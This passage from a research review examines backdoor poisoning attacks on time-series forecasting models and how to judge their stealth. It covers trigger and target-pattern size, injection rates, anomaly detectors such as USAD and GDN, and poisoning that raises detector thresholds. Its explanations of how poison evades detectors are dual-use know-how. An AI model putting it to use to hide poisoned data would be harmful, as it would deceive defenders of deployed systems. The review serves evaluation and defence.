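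An attacker may also choose frequencies for their effect on the model. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on Time Series Classification in the Frequency Domain* (2025) argues that triggers borrowed from computer vision are ineffective on time series. Xiang and colleagues say that its attack, FreqBack, uses differences in how strongly a model reacts to each frequency band. The bands that affect the model most may not be the ones where the series naturally varies, so an effective trigger's spectrum may look unusual.

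### The same change in three settings

Suppose an attacker adds 0.1 to one reading in a series scaled from 0 to 1. The table compares a smooth series with one that is noisy by day and nearly flat at night. All the numbers are invented. The typical step is the average difference between neighbouring readings in the original series.

| | Smooth series | Noisy series, day | Noisy series, night |
|---|---|---|---|
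| Original readings | 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53, 0.54 | 0.50, 0.66, 0.47, 0.58, 0.41 | 0.050, 0.055, 0.050, 0.045, 0.050 |
| Poisoned readings | 0.50, 0.51, 0.62, 0.53, 0.54 | 0.50, 0.66, 0.57, 0.58, 0.41 | 0.050, 0.055, 0.150, 0.045, 0.050 |
| Largest change | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| RMS over the five readings | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Largest step, original | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.005 |
| Largest step, poisoned | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.105 |
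| Change divided by typical step | 10 | 0.6 | 20 |

Both measures of size give the same result in all three columns, and all the poisoned values stay within 0 to 1. But the change produces an obvious spike in the smooth series and at night, while by day it makes the noisy series slightly smoother.

A fixed limit on smoothness gives the wrong answer here. A limit that flagged any step above 0.15 would reject the original daytime readings and miss both obvious spikes. Dividing the change by the typical step works better, but only if the evaluator calculates the typical step from nearby readings. If the evaluator instead averaged over equal numbers of day and night readings, the typical step of the noisy series would be about 0.08, and the same change would score 1.2 both by day and by night.

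An experiment by Xiang and colleagues also suggests that how visible a change is depends on the data around it. To check their detectors, they shifted readings in six datasets by three times each series' standard deviation. The AUC of one detector, USAD, ranged from 0.63 on weather data to 0.94 on one of the electricity transformer datasets.

### Comparing readings with the same time of day

Many series follow a daily cycle, so the largest movements are often legitimate. Traffic, for example, rises steeply every morning. Obioma and colleagues therefore score each movement against others at the same time of day. They subtract the median score for that time and divide by the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme readings barely affect.

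They tested how much the time-of-day comparison matters by removing it from one stage of their detector. The detector then found 2,763 of the 2,765 attacked channels, compared with 2,759 before, but the number of unattacked channels it wrongly flagged rose from 124 to 394.

Comparing a value with those at the same hour on other days is less useful for series without a strong daily cycle. Obioma and colleagues measured how much of each channel's variation its average daily pattern could predict. The median was 80% on PEMS03 and 69% on electricity data, but only 8% on weather data. In the weather data, the other channels' values at the same moment predicted a median of more than 99% of a channel's variation, although this failed for a few channels. If a temperature reading jumps, related measurements from the same station may therefore be a better check than yesterday's temperature at the same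 hour.

An evaluator should calculate normal variation from the original series, because the poisoned one contains so many poisoning events that their false readings would affect the estimate. When Obioma and colleagues moved the attacked stretches by whole days to find ordinary stretches for comparison, 50% to 72% of the new positions overlapped another poisoning event on the same channel.

### Counting the target pattern as well as the trigger

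Because a forecasting attack writes its false answer into the series, a measurement that covers only the trigger leaves out part of the evidence.

The omitted part can be the larger one. In the earlier invented example, the trigger's offsets are 4, −3, 3 and −4 vehicles, and the target pattern's offsets are 10, 20, 30, 40, 30, 20 and 10. If the road would otherwise have carried a steady 200 vehicles, an evaluator could describe this poison in several ways. The last three rows assume the standard injection rates and no overlap between events.

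| What the evaluator measures | Result, in vehicles |
|---|---|
| Largest change, trigger only | 4 |
| Largest change, trigger and target pattern | 40 |
| RMS over the 4 trigger steps | 3.5 |
| RMS over all 11 altered steps | 20.1 |
| RMS over the whole of an attacked channel | 11.6 |
| RMS over all channels | 6.3 |
| RMS over all channels, trigger only | 0.7 |

All seven results are correct, but a reader who sees 0.7 will get a very different impression from one who sees 40. Averaging over every channel is especially misleading because most channels contain no poison. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar problem in defences that score whole windows, because the clean channels dominate the score.

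An attacker can also shrink the trigger more freely than the target pattern. On PEMS03, Obioma and colleagues trained a version of BackTime with four times the usual penalty on the trigger's size. Its implanted effect was 0.793, almost the same as the ordinary version's 0.806. But the model learns to forecast the target pattern, so shrinking that pattern also shrinks the false forecast. An evaluation that counts only the trigger would therefore give an attack a better score for shrinking the part that is easiest to shrink.

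For live inputs, measuring the trigger alone is correct, since they contain no target pattern.

### What a 3% injection rate means

Multiplying the standard injection rates, 3% of time steps and 30% of channels, gives 0.9%, which a reader could easily mistake for the share of the data that the attacker altered. Since each event alters 11 steps, the true share can be 11 times as large:

Share of an attacked channel's steps = 0.03 × 11 = 33%

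Share of all values = 0.33 × 0.30 = 9.9%

On the training part of PEMS03, this comes to about 556,000 altered readings out of 5.6 million.

These figures are maximums that assume no events overlap. If the attacker chose the moments at random and allowed overlaps, an average of 28% of an attacked channel's steps (1 − 0.97¹¹) and 8.5% of all values would change. BackTime's events are not placed at random, however. Obioma and colleagues found that 85% of them fell within one sixth of the day on electricity data when the attack was designed against the iTransformer model. Such clustering makes overlaps more likely unless the attacker keeps events apart, so an evaluator should count the altered steps directly.

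The share of training windows that are poisoned is harder to state, because it depends on which of an event's 34 windows count as poisoned. At a 3% rate, evenly spaced events occur about every 33 steps, so nearly every window contains at least one false reading. If the events occur at random moments, about 64% of windows do. Stricter definitions of a poisoned window give much lower shares, as the table shows for evenly spaced events.

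| What counts as poisoned | Share |
|---|---|
| Time steps at which an event is placed | 3% |
| Windows with the complete trigger in the history and the complete target pattern in the future | 3% |
| Windows with the complete trigger in the history and at least part of the target pattern in the future | 21% |
| Time steps altered on an attacked channel | 33% |
| All values in the training series | 9.9% |
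| Windows with any altered reading | about 100% |

Poisoning rates from different kinds of attack are not comparable because they can be shares of different things. TSBA's 10% is a share of separate, non-overlapping recordings. Its trigger runs the length of a recording, so it alters up to 10% of all readings, about the same as BackTime does at a nominal 3%. BadTime's default rate is also 10%, but of training windows. Each poisoned window has 28 altered input readings, 14 on each of two channels, and a 52-step target pattern. These changes do not affect neighbouring windows.

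An evaluation should report the number of events, the share of time steps altered on the attacked channels and the share of all values altered, counting overlapping steps once. It should also give the lengths of the history, forecast, trigger and target pattern, so that readers can work out how many windows each event appears in.

The most informative measures of size are the largest change and the RMS change over the altered steps, reported separately for the trigger and the target pattern. The evaluator should calculate both from the differences between the altered readings and the originals, and also divide them by the channel's normal variation at that time of day. The largest value across all events matters as well as the typical one, because a single conspicuous event may make an inspector suspicious.

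## Using anomaly detectors to test whether the poison can be seen

A defender who doesn't have the original series can only check whether the data looks unusual. Researchers imitate this check with anomaly detectors, which learn how a series normally behaves and score how far each part departs from that. If the poisoned parts score no higher than the clean ones, researchers usually call the attack stealthy. However, a poor detector would give the same result, so the result depends on the quality of the detector as well as on how well the poison is hidden.

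### The procedure

The test has five steps:

1. Choose the detectors. Lin and colleagues used two neural networks, USAD and GDN, to inspect BackTime's poison. Xiang and colleagues used the same two, and Liu and colleagues used only USAD.
2. Train the detectors, normally on clean data.
3. Score every time step or window of the data under inspection.
4. Set a threshold and flag everything that scores above it. An evaluator who reports only AUC can skip this step.
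5. Compare the scores or flags with the positions that the attacker poisoned.

What a detector flags as unusual depends on its training data. Lin and colleagues and Liu and colleagues trained their detectors on the clean test split and then inspected the poisoned training split. On PEMS03, this means training on about 18 days of traffic and inspecting about 55 others. If the 55 days include a public holiday and the 18 do not, clean steps on the holiday will get high scores, which makes the poison harder to pick out. Xiang and colleagues trained on the clean data that precedes the test split and inspected the test period. A defender with no clean data would have to train on the poisoned series, and the detector may then treat the poison as normal.

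Finally, the evaluator has to decide which time steps count as poisoned. Liu and colleagues write that they treated the time steps with triggers as anomalies. Taken literally, this means that the target patterns counted as clean data. At the standard injection rate, with no overlaps, a detector that ranked every target-pattern step as most anomalous and guessed on the rest would have an AUC of about 0.38. This is worse than chance, even though the detector would have found 7 of the 11 false readings in every poisoning event.

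### How USAD and GDN score a series

Audibert, Michiardi and colleagues (2020) designed USAD to monitor computer systems at the telecoms company Orange. It is a kind of autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a window of data into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the window from them. After training on normal data, an autoencoder rebuilds normal windows well and unusual ones badly, so the rebuilding error can serve as an anomaly score.

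USAD contains two autoencoders, AE₁ and AE₂, which share the part that compresses the data. As *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) describes, both first learn to rebuild the training windows. AE₂ then learns to distinguish real windows from those that AE₁ has rebuilt, while AE₁ learns to fool it. The score for a window y combines two errors:

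score = α |y − AE₁(y)| + β |y − AE₂(AE₁(y))|, where α + β = 1

Training the two autoencoders against each other makes the score rise more sharply on data unlike the training data, according to *Distinguishing indistinguishable attractors* (2026). For example, suppose a sensor records 220 vehicles, AE₁ rebuilds this as 204, and AE₂ rebuilds the 204 as 201. With equal weights, the reading adds 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 19 = 17.5 to the score. A normal reading of 200, rebuilt as 198 and then 199, adds 1.5. Because the score covers all channels, the 251 unaltered channels in PEMS03 can hide the errors on the 107 altered ones.

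GDN, the Graph Deviation Network, instead predicts each channel from related ones. Deng and Hooi (2021), in *Graph Neural Network-Based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*, designed it for systems such as water treatment plants, where opening a valve changes the pressure and flow elsewhere. GDN learns which sensors behave alike, and forecasts each sensor's next reading from its own recent history and that of the sensors most similar to it. It then calculates a score for each time step:

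1. Take the absolute difference between the forecast and the reading on each channel.
2. Subtract the channel's median error and divide by its interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of its errors. This keeps noisy channels from dominating.
3. Take the highest result across all the channels.
4. Average the scores of neighbouring time steps, to smooth out brief spikes.

If GDN forecasts 201 vehicles and the sensor records 220, the error is 19. With a median error of 4 and an interquartile range of 5, the channel's score is (19 − 4) / 5 = 3. A single false channel can raise the score of the whole time step only if no other channel scores higher. Among 358 channels, one may well score 5 by chance, and the false reading then has no effect on the time step's score. The smoothing also weakens the signal from a short trigger. If the attacker has poisoned the related sensors too, their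 false histories may bring the forecast closer to the false reading.

Deng and Hooi assume that the training data contain only normal readings. They set a strict threshold, flagging a time step only if its score exceeds the highest score in a separate validation set.

### BackTime's poisoned training series

Lin and colleagues ran both detectors on BackTime's poison in five datasets.

| Dataset | GDN, AUC | GDN, F1 | USAD, AUC | USAD, F1 |
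|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 0.545 | 0.501 | 0.515 | 0.000 |
| PEMS04 | 0.527 | 0.497 | 0.518 | 0.000 |
| PEMS08 | 0.533 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.067 |
| Weather | 0.645 | 0.602 | 0.539 | 0.000 |
| ETTm1 | 0.537 | 0.497 | 0.528 | 0.000 |

They conclude that the detectors performed close to chance. Nine of the ten AUCs support this, as they lie between 0.49 and 0.55. The exception is GDN on weather data, where a poisoned step scored higher than a clean one in almost two out of three comparisons.

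The F1 scores are harder to interpret, because Lin and colleagues do not say how they set the thresholds. They take scores near 0.5 or near 0 as signs of guessing, but the F1 of a guess depends on how many steps the detector flags. If a third of the steps contain poison, random flags give these results:

| Share of steps flagged at random | F1 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.40 |
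| 100% | 0.50 |

On four of the five datasets, GDN's F1 is almost exactly what a detector would get by flagging every step. This may be because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest F1, and that threshold is very low for a nearly random detector. The series could also have changed so much between the two periods that almost every step exceeded the threshold.

An F1 of 0 means that the detector flagged no poisoned steps. Up to 5,200 steps of the PEMS03 training series contain poison, so even 20 random flags would almost certainly have hit one. USAD probably flagged hardly anything because its threshold was too high for this data. With the same anomaly scores and a threshold low enough to flag every step, its F1 would have been about 0.5. The gap between GDN's 0.5 and USAD's 0 therefore doesn't show that GDN was the better detector.

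Liu and colleagues repeated the USAD test on the three traffic datasets and found BackTime easier to detect than Lin and colleagues had, with AUCs of 0.528 on PEMS03, 0.575 on PEMS04 and 0.539 on PEMS08. The PEMS04 result is 0.056 higher than in the earlier study. The poison was not identical, since Liu and colleagues chose new channels at each poisoning event, but a difference this large makes it hard to rank attacks by small gaps in AUC. Their own attack, TDBA, had AUCs between 0.495 and 0.531. On PEMS04, BackTime's AUC was about 0.08 higher than TDBA's. That is the only dataset where BackTime was more visible than TDBA by clearly more than the difference between the two studies' results for BackTime.

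### Checking the detectors with an obvious change

Neither study reports whether its detectors could have found a more obvious change. An evaluator can test this with a positive control, which means adding a deliberately visible change to the data and checking whether the detector flags it. Xiang and colleagues did this by shifting the readings at the positions of BadTime's trigger by three standard deviations. The table shows the AUC and, in brackets, the true positive rate at a threshold that flags 5% of clean items. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 and a true positive rate of 5%. The attack results are averages over six forecasting models.

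| Dataset | Detector | BackTime | BadTime | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | USAD | 0.638 (9.8%) | 0.505 (5.2%) | 0.884 (38.2%) |
| ETTh1 | GDN | 0.597 (5.4%) | 0.502 (5.0%) | 0.976 (85.8%) |
| ETTh2 | USAD | 0.701 (8.5%) | 0.482 (4.5%) | 0.941 (46.1%) |
| ETTh2 | GDN | 0.801 (5.8%) | 0.543 (4.8%) | 0.999 (99.9%) |
| ETTm1 | USAD | 0.630 (10.8%) | 0.581 (8.0%) | 0.762 (25.4%) |
| ETTm1 | GDN | 0.643 (12.7%) | 0.509 (5.1%) | 0.742 (27.2%) |
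| ETTm2 | USAD | 0.434 (4.8%) | 0.440 (4.9%) | 0.921 (44.7%) |
| ETTm2 | GDN | 0.641 (2.9%) | 0.632 (4.3%) | 1.000 (100%) |
| Weather | USAD | 0.541 (6.1%) | 0.539 (6.0%) | 0.633 (20.5%) |
| Weather | GDN | 0.577 (4.8%) | 0.555 (4.9%) | 0.909 (66.6%) |
| Exchange rates | USAD | 0.456 (0.0%) | 0.487 (5.6%) | 0.835 (57.3%) |
| Exchange rates | GDN | 0.585 (0.0%) | 0.514 (5.8%) | 0.940 (4.4%) |

On ETTh1, ETTh2 and ETTm1, which all contain data from electricity transformers, the detectors had AUCs of 0.60 to 0.80 for BackTime's poison and 0.48 to 0.58 for BadTime's. On ETTm2 and weather data, the two attacks were almost equally hard to detect.

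A detector's failure to flag poisoned data is stronger evidence of stealth if the detector catches the control. On ETTh2, GDN caught nearly every item shifted by three standard deviations but did little better than chance on BadTime's triggers, so the triggers are much harder for GDN to detect than a shift of that size. On weather data, USAD's AUC was only 0.633 for the control, so its failure to detect a smaller change is weak evidence that the change is stealthy.

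The detectors look worse when judged by true positive rate than by AUC. GDN's AUC of 0.801 on ETTh2 is the highest for either attack, but at the stricter threshold GDN caught only 5.8% of the poison, about what random guessing would catch. The poison tended to score above average but not among the highest scores, which are the ones a defender would investigate.

GDN's result on the exchange-rate control is an extreme case, with an AUC of 0.940 but a true positive rate of 4.4%. This could happen if about 6% of the clean items scored above nearly all the shifted ones, perhaps because exchange rates had moved to levels absent from the training data. Shifted items would then score higher than clean ones in 94% of comparisons, but a defender who tolerated only 5% false alarms would detect almost none of them. GDN also caught none of BackTime's poison on this dataset, but this can't be credited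 to the attack's stealth because GDN missed nearly all of the control too. USAD's miss on the same data is better evidence of stealth, because USAD caught 57% of the control.

### How far the results allow a comparison of the two attacks

The table seems to show that BadTime is stealthier than BackTime, but only the BackTime data contained target patterns for the detectors to find.

These target patterns were also much longer than BackTime's original 7-step pattern, because Xiang and colleagues gave BackTime the 52-step hump that BadTime uses. Lin and colleagues had limited the original pattern to 0.4 standard deviations and the trigger to 0.2. On ETTh1, the errors of clean models suggest that the hump lies roughly one standard deviation from ordinary readings. The detectors may therefore have found a long, large target pattern that the original attack doesn't contain.

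The set-up also affects results on the datasets that both studies used. On ETTm1, Lin and colleagues report AUCs for BackTime of 0.537 with GDN and 0.528 with USAD, about 0.1 lower than those of Xiang and colleagues. On weather data, Lin and colleagues' AUC with GDN is higher, at 0.645 compared with 0.577. The studies trained and ran their detectors on different parts of each series, so the length of the target pattern is only one possible cause of these differences.

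To compare the triggers, an evaluator should insert both into the same clean inputs and inspect the results. To compare what each attack leaves in the training data, the evaluator must insert each attack's complete poison into the same series. For BadTime this second test would be hypothetical, but it would show how visible the attack would be if the attacker had to hand over the data.

Xiang and colleagues also report that BadTime's AUC stays around 0.5 as the attacker poisons more of the training windows. This is limited evidence that the extra poisoning would go unnoticed, because the detectors learned from clean data and inspected only triggered inputs. The number of poisoned windows could therefore affect the AUC only by changing the trigger that the attack learned. The number of channels that carry the trigger had a larger effect. In one experiment on ETTh1, GDN's AUC rose from 0.502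 with the default two channels to 0.609 with three.

### False alarms when poison is rare

Even a detector that does better than chance can be useless in practice. Suppose a defender screens 10,000 windows, of which 100 contain poison. If the detector catches 8% of the poisoned windows, BadTime's highest average in the table above, and flags 5% of the clean ones, it flags 8 poisoned windows and 495 clean ones.

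| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 8 | 495 | 503 |

Only 8 of the 503 alarms (1.6%) are correct, whereas flagging windows at random would be correct 1% of the time. The defender would have to check about 63 alarms for each poisoned window found, and would still miss 92 of the 100 poisoned windows.

Even if a detector caught all 100 poisoned windows at the same 5% false positive rate, 83% of its alarms would be false. A detector that catches only 8 poisoned windows would have to flag no more than 8 of the 9,900 clean ones, a false positive rate of 0.08%, for half of its alarms to be correct. None of the three studies reports how its detectors perform at such a low rate. The 5% rate is already a burden on live data, because it produces about 14 false alarms a day when there is one score every five minutes, as in PEMS03.

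The same calculation gives a much higher share of correct alarms for a training series in which a third of the steps contain poison. If a detector caught 12.7% of these steps, which is GDN's rate for BackTime on ETTm1, and flagged 5% of the clean ones, 56% of its alarms would be correct. Most of the increase comes from the amount of poison, since random flags would be correct 33% of the time.

A defender who screens training data needs to confirm only a few poisoning events to justify rejecting the whole series. But to confirm an alarm, someone has to recognise the poison on closer inspection, and Lin and colleagues chose detectors because people find altered time series hard to spot.

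### How good the detectors are

Liu and colleagues call USAD a representative method, but researchers have long disputed which anomaly detectors work well on time series. One reason is a scoring rule called point adjustment. Anomalies often last many time steps, and under this rule a detector that flags any one of those steps gets credit for all of them.

Random flags score highly under point adjustment. Suppose a series of 10,000 steps contains ten anomalies of 100 steps each, and a detector flags 3% of all steps at random. It has a 95% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of flagging at least one step in any given anomaly, so on average about 950 of the 1,000 anomalous steps count as detected, with about 270 false alarms. Its F1 is 0.86, compared with 0.05 without the adjustment.

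This happens on real data too. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) cites a finding that random scores beat every leading model on SWaT and WADI, two widely used datasets from industrial control systems. In later work with stricter measures, simple baselines such as principal component analysis (PCA) beat elaborate neural networks. PCA reconstructs each reading from a few linear combinations of the channels, and large reconstruction errors suggest an anomaly. *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025) also found in its own review that PCA reconstruction outperformed both other simple methods and complex networks.

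Liu and Paparrizos (2024), in *The Elephant in the Room*, tested 40 detectors on 1,070 series that they had checked for wrong labels and other flaws. Statistical methods and simpler networks often outperformed more advanced ones on this benchmark, called TSB-AD. Neural networks showed promise on series with many channels, the kind that forecasting backdoors target. The results therefore support running simple detectors alongside USAD and GDN rather than replacing them, which none of the three studies of forecasting backdoors did.

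More recent work hasn't settled the matter. Another corrected benchmark, *TAB*, came out in 2025. *PaAno* (2026), which compares a new detector with 46 others, still warns that point adjustment and threshold tuning make detectors look more effective than they are. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* analyses 37 measures and blames flawed evaluation for the uncertainty about which detectors perform best.

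Studies of poisoned data can repeat the mistake behind point adjustment if they count a poisoning event as found when a detector flags any one of its steps. If each event lasts 11 steps, a detector that flags 5% of steps at random will "find" about 43% of the events. Counting events this way can make sense, because one correct alarm may be enough to expose an event, but the evaluator should also report the score that random flagging would get.

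### Random detectors and the choice of measure

Researchers have replaced point adjustment with several stricter measures. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested whether these measures can also make a random detector look good. The main test used 250 series with one anomaly each. Lyu counted how often a random detector reached at least 90% of the score of the best of six real detectors, first when it had a single attempt and then when only the best of several attempts was reported.

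| Measure | 1 attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1, which rewards alarms close to an anomaly | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| AUC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| VUS-PR, a version that tolerates slightly early or late alarms | 2% | 5% | 8% |

Every measure in the table exposed most of the random detectors when each had a single attempt. AUC failed when Lyu picked the best of many attempts, because a random detector's AUC on a single short anomaly varies widely around 0.5. The area under the precision–recall curve stays low for a random detector, because the detector's expected precision equals the share of anomalous steps, which had a median of 0.34% in these series.

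Chance affects a detector's AUC less when the poisoned series has hundreds of events. If PEMS03's roughly 470 events were independent, a random detector's AUC would typically vary by about 0.015. The true variation is probably larger because BackTime's events tend to cluster at the same times of day.

Selective reporting is still a risk, but towards a low AUC rather than a high one. Someone who wants to show that an attack is stealthy could try several detectors, training runs or settings and report only the lowest AUC. An evaluation should therefore give the results of every detector and run. The area under the precision–recall curve is also worth reporting, together with its value for a random detector. A random detector would score 0.33 if a third of the steps were poisoned and 0.01 if 1% were, so these scores are not comparable across attacks with different amounts of poison.

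### Whether a miss shows stealth or a weak detector

A positive control is most informative when it resembles the poison. Measured in standard deviations, the shift that Xiang and colleagues used is 15 times the limit on BackTime's trigger and 7.5 times the limit on its target pattern. It also moves readings away from the mean, where they are most likely to look extreme. A detector could find this control and still miss changes the size of BackTime's.

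An evaluator can run the detector on a series of controls, for example unoptimised shifts of 0.2, 0.4, 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations, at the same positions and on the same number of channels as the poison. Suppose the detector reliably finds shifts of 1 standard deviation or more but misses those of 0.4. If it also misses a poison whose largest change is 0.3 standard deviations, the poison may be too small for this detector, which would also have missed an unoptimised change of that size. If it misses a poison with changes of 2 standard deviations, the attacker has probably hidden the poison well, for example by making it smooth or placing it where the series is already noisy.

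When the evaluator inspects a training series, the controls should contain target patterns as well as triggers. The test should also include simple detectors, such as PCA reconstruction and a comparison of each reading with others at the same time of day. If a simple method finds the poison and USAD doesn't, USAD is weak on this data, and the evaluator should not call the attack stealthy.

Even a broad set of such detectors can miss a pattern that is suspicious only because it repeats. USAD and GDN judge each window or time step largely on its own, so they will not flag a pattern that looks ordinary each time, however often it occurs. Obioma and colleagues instead searched for the repeated target pattern and identified 99.8% of the attacked channels in tests that included BackTime's poison.

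## When the detector itself learns from poisoned data

In the stealth tests, USAD and GDN had clean data to learn from. A defender without clean data must fit the detector to the suspect series itself, as Obioma and colleagues do when they use an untrusted series as its own reference. The poison can then lower the anomaly scores of false readings and raise the threshold for an alarm.

### How a few large values move a threshold

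A common rule sets the threshold three standard deviations above the mean score in the training data. Suppose ten clean time steps have anomaly scores of 7, 8, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 12 and 13. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, so the threshold is 16. Two poisoned steps that score 30 would be far above it. But if those two steps are in the training data, the mean rises to 13.3, the standard deviation to 8.0 and the threshold to 37.3, so the detector misses both.

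A threshold based on the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) moves much less. The MAD is the median distance of the scores from their median, and it is 2 for the ten clean scores. Statisticians multiply it by about 1.486 to make it comparable with a standard deviation.

| Training scores | Mean + 3 standard deviations | Median + 3 × 1.486 × MAD |
|---|---|---|
| 10 clean | 16.0 | 18.9 |
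| 10 clean, 2 poisoned | 37.3 | 19.4 |
| 10 clean, 5 poisoned | 46.3 | 29.8 |

The poisoned scores in the last row still exceed the robust threshold, but only by 0.2. With eight poisoned scores, 44% of the total, the threshold rises to 34.8 and the poisoned scores fall below it. In theory, an attacker must poison half the data to move a median or a MAD arbitrarily far, but a threshold can become useless before that.

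The ordinary threshold, three standard deviations above the mean, fails at a much smaller share of poison. If a share p of the training scores all have the same high value, that value is at most √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the mean. At p = 10% the limit is exactly 3, so the poisoned scores can never exceed the threshold, however high they are. BackTime can alter up to a third of the time steps, which would lower the limit to 1.4. A robust threshold would help against BackTime only if the poisoned steps scored clearly higher than the clean ones, and in most tests they did not.

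### Sudden and gradual poisoning of a network monitor

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, measured how poisoning affects a detector that monitors an internet backbone for surges such as denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. The detector uses PCA to reconstruct the traffic volumes on the network's links from the combinations that vary most, and raises an alarm when the unexplained part is large. While the detector's training data are being collected, the attacker sends junk traffic along the route of the planned attack. PCA then treats variation along that route as normal, so less of a later surge is left unexplained.

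The researchers used traffic from Abilene, an American research network, recorded every five minutes in 2004. They trained the detector on one week and tested it on the next, poisoning each of 144 routes in turn. For each route, they simulated an attack in each of the test week's 2,016 intervals and calculated the miss rate, the share of attacks that raised no alarm.

| What the attacker knows | Average rise in traffic on the affected links | Miss rate |
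|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 0% | 3.67% |
| Current traffic on one link | 10% | 28% |
| All traffic, including future traffic | 10% | 38% |

The researchers included the last attacker, which is unrealistic, to find the limits of the method. An earlier version of the work, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), reported a miss rate of 24% for the attacker who watches one link, also with 10% more traffic. It also found that using more components did not protect PCA.

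Lowering the threshold would not have solved the problem either. As junk traffic increased, the detector caught fewer attacks and raised fewer false alarms. With 20% more traffic, it caught about as many attacks as guessing would at any given false-alarm rate.

Rubinstein and colleagues also tested an attacker who starts with a little junk traffic and adds more each week. The operator retrained the detector weekly, after discarding every interval that the current detector flagged. This filter removed only about 5% of the junk traffic when the attacker increased traffic on the affected links by 1%, 2% or 5% a week. After three weeks, the miss rate reached 50% with 5% weekly growth and passed 70% with 15% weekly growth, although the filter initially caught more of the junk traffic at the higher rate.

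A sudden attack needed about 18% more traffic in a single week to reach a 50% miss rate. The gradual attack increased traffic by 5% a week, which compounds to 16% over three weeks, so the total increase was nearly as large. Its main advantage is that no single week brings a large jump. The two results also come from different data. The gradual tests used simulated traffic with a stable weekly pattern, because the real traffic changed so much that the PCA detector often worked badly from one week to the next even without poison.

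The robust detector, also called ANTIDOTE, looks for the combinations of links with the largest MAD instead of the largest variance. It sets its threshold from the median and MAD of the unexplained traffic, using a distribution that allows for more extreme values than the normal curve. Against the attacker who watches one link, it roughly halved the miss rate at each level of poisoning. At 10% more traffic, that would still leave about 14% of attacks undetected, nearly four times the original detector's miss rate on clean data.

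ANTIDOTE resisted gradual poisoning better than ordinary PCA. After the junk traffic had grown by 2% a week for ten weeks, ANTIDOTE missed fewer than 20% of attacks, while PCA missed more than 50%. When the junk traffic grew by 5% or 15% a week, ANTIDOTE's miss rate rose at first and then fell, because it rejected more of the poison before each retraining. However, the researchers had designed their strongest attack against ordinary PCA, and an attacker who targeted ANTIDOTE might succeed more often.

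### How much poison a water plant's detector needed

Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, first chose an attack that the detector should miss, then measured how much poisoned data this required. Their data came from SWaT, a small water treatment plant built for security research, which recorded 51 sensor and actuator values every second. They simulated seven attacks in which a false water level could make a tank overflow or run dry.

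The detector was an autoencoder that modelled three or four related signals at a time. The attacker could falsify one sensor's readings and knew everything about the detector. At each retraining, the detector learned only from data that had raised no alarm, so the attacker had to move the false readings towards the planned attack in small steps. Kravchik and colleagues counted the poisoning as successful only if the final detector missed the planned attack and raised no false alarms on normal data.

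They tried two ways of choosing the steps. The simpler one interpolated between normal readings and the planned attack, taking the largest step that would not raise an alarm. The table shows how many poisoning samples this method needed when the detector examined sequences of 2 or 30 time steps. The first column gives each attack's number in the SWaT dataset.

| Attack | Alarm threshold | Sequences of 2 steps | Sequences of 30 steps |
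|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 8 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 1 | 15 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 3 | Failed |
| 31 | 0.1 | 11 | 39 |
| 32 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| 33 | 0.2 | 2 | 19 |
| 36 | 0.2 | 1 | 32 |

These counts make the attack look easier than it is, because each poisoning sample is a whole stretch of false signal, not a single reading. In separate tests on artificial waves, each sample contained 1,000 time steps, although the attack it prepared for lasted only 40. Many of those tests required several times as much poison as original training data. Over such a long period, normal changes in the plant could undo the poisoning, or an operator could notice it.

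Poisoning was much harder at a lower threshold. Attacks 3 and 16 change the water level slowly, and at a threshold of 0.2 they needed only one or two samples at every sequence length. At 0.1, attack 16 failed with sequences of 10 steps or more. Kravchik and colleagues found that the threshold could go as low as 0.05 on SWaT without causing false alarms, so an operator could have lowered it to make poisoning harder. Longer sequences also did little harm to detection, as the detector's average F1 fell only from 0.846 with single steps to 0.828 with sequences of 30.

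Running two detectors at once made poisoning harder still. On the artificial waves, one attack needed 8 samples against a detector that used 2-step sequences and 5 against one that used 22-step sequences. It needed 62 when both detectors ran together and either could raise the alarm.

Kravchik and colleagues showed that a well-informed attacker can poison such a detector, but they did not estimate how often attacks would succeed in a real plant. They did not have the true water levels during the recorded attacks, so they recreated the attacks on normal data. Their methods were also too slow to generate poison in real time.

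### Contaminated training data in recent tests

Many benchmarks contain anomalies in their training data by accident. *Supervision Recovery for Time Series Anomaly Detection via Context-Anchored Pairing* (2026) reports them in 122 of the 259 training series in a Yahoo dataset. In the TODS dataset, about 74% of training windows contained at least one anomaly, although the share of anomalous time steps may be much lower.

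Deliberate contamination allows a cleaner test. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, trained 11 detectors on normal SWaT data to which they had added attack readings, in amounts from 1% to 10% of the size of the clean training set. For six of the detectors, the table shows the lowest average F1 each had in any test.

| Detector | How it scores data | F1, clean training | Lowest F1, contaminated training |
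|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in rebuilding a sequence | 0.881 | 0.439 |
| Local outlier factor | Density compared with nearby training points | 0.876 | 0.216 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training point | 0.848 | 0.200 |
| PCA | Error in rebuilding a reading | 0.813 | 0.768 |
| Histograms | Rarity of each channel's value | 0.771 | 0.764 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits isolate a reading | 0.733 | 0.733 |

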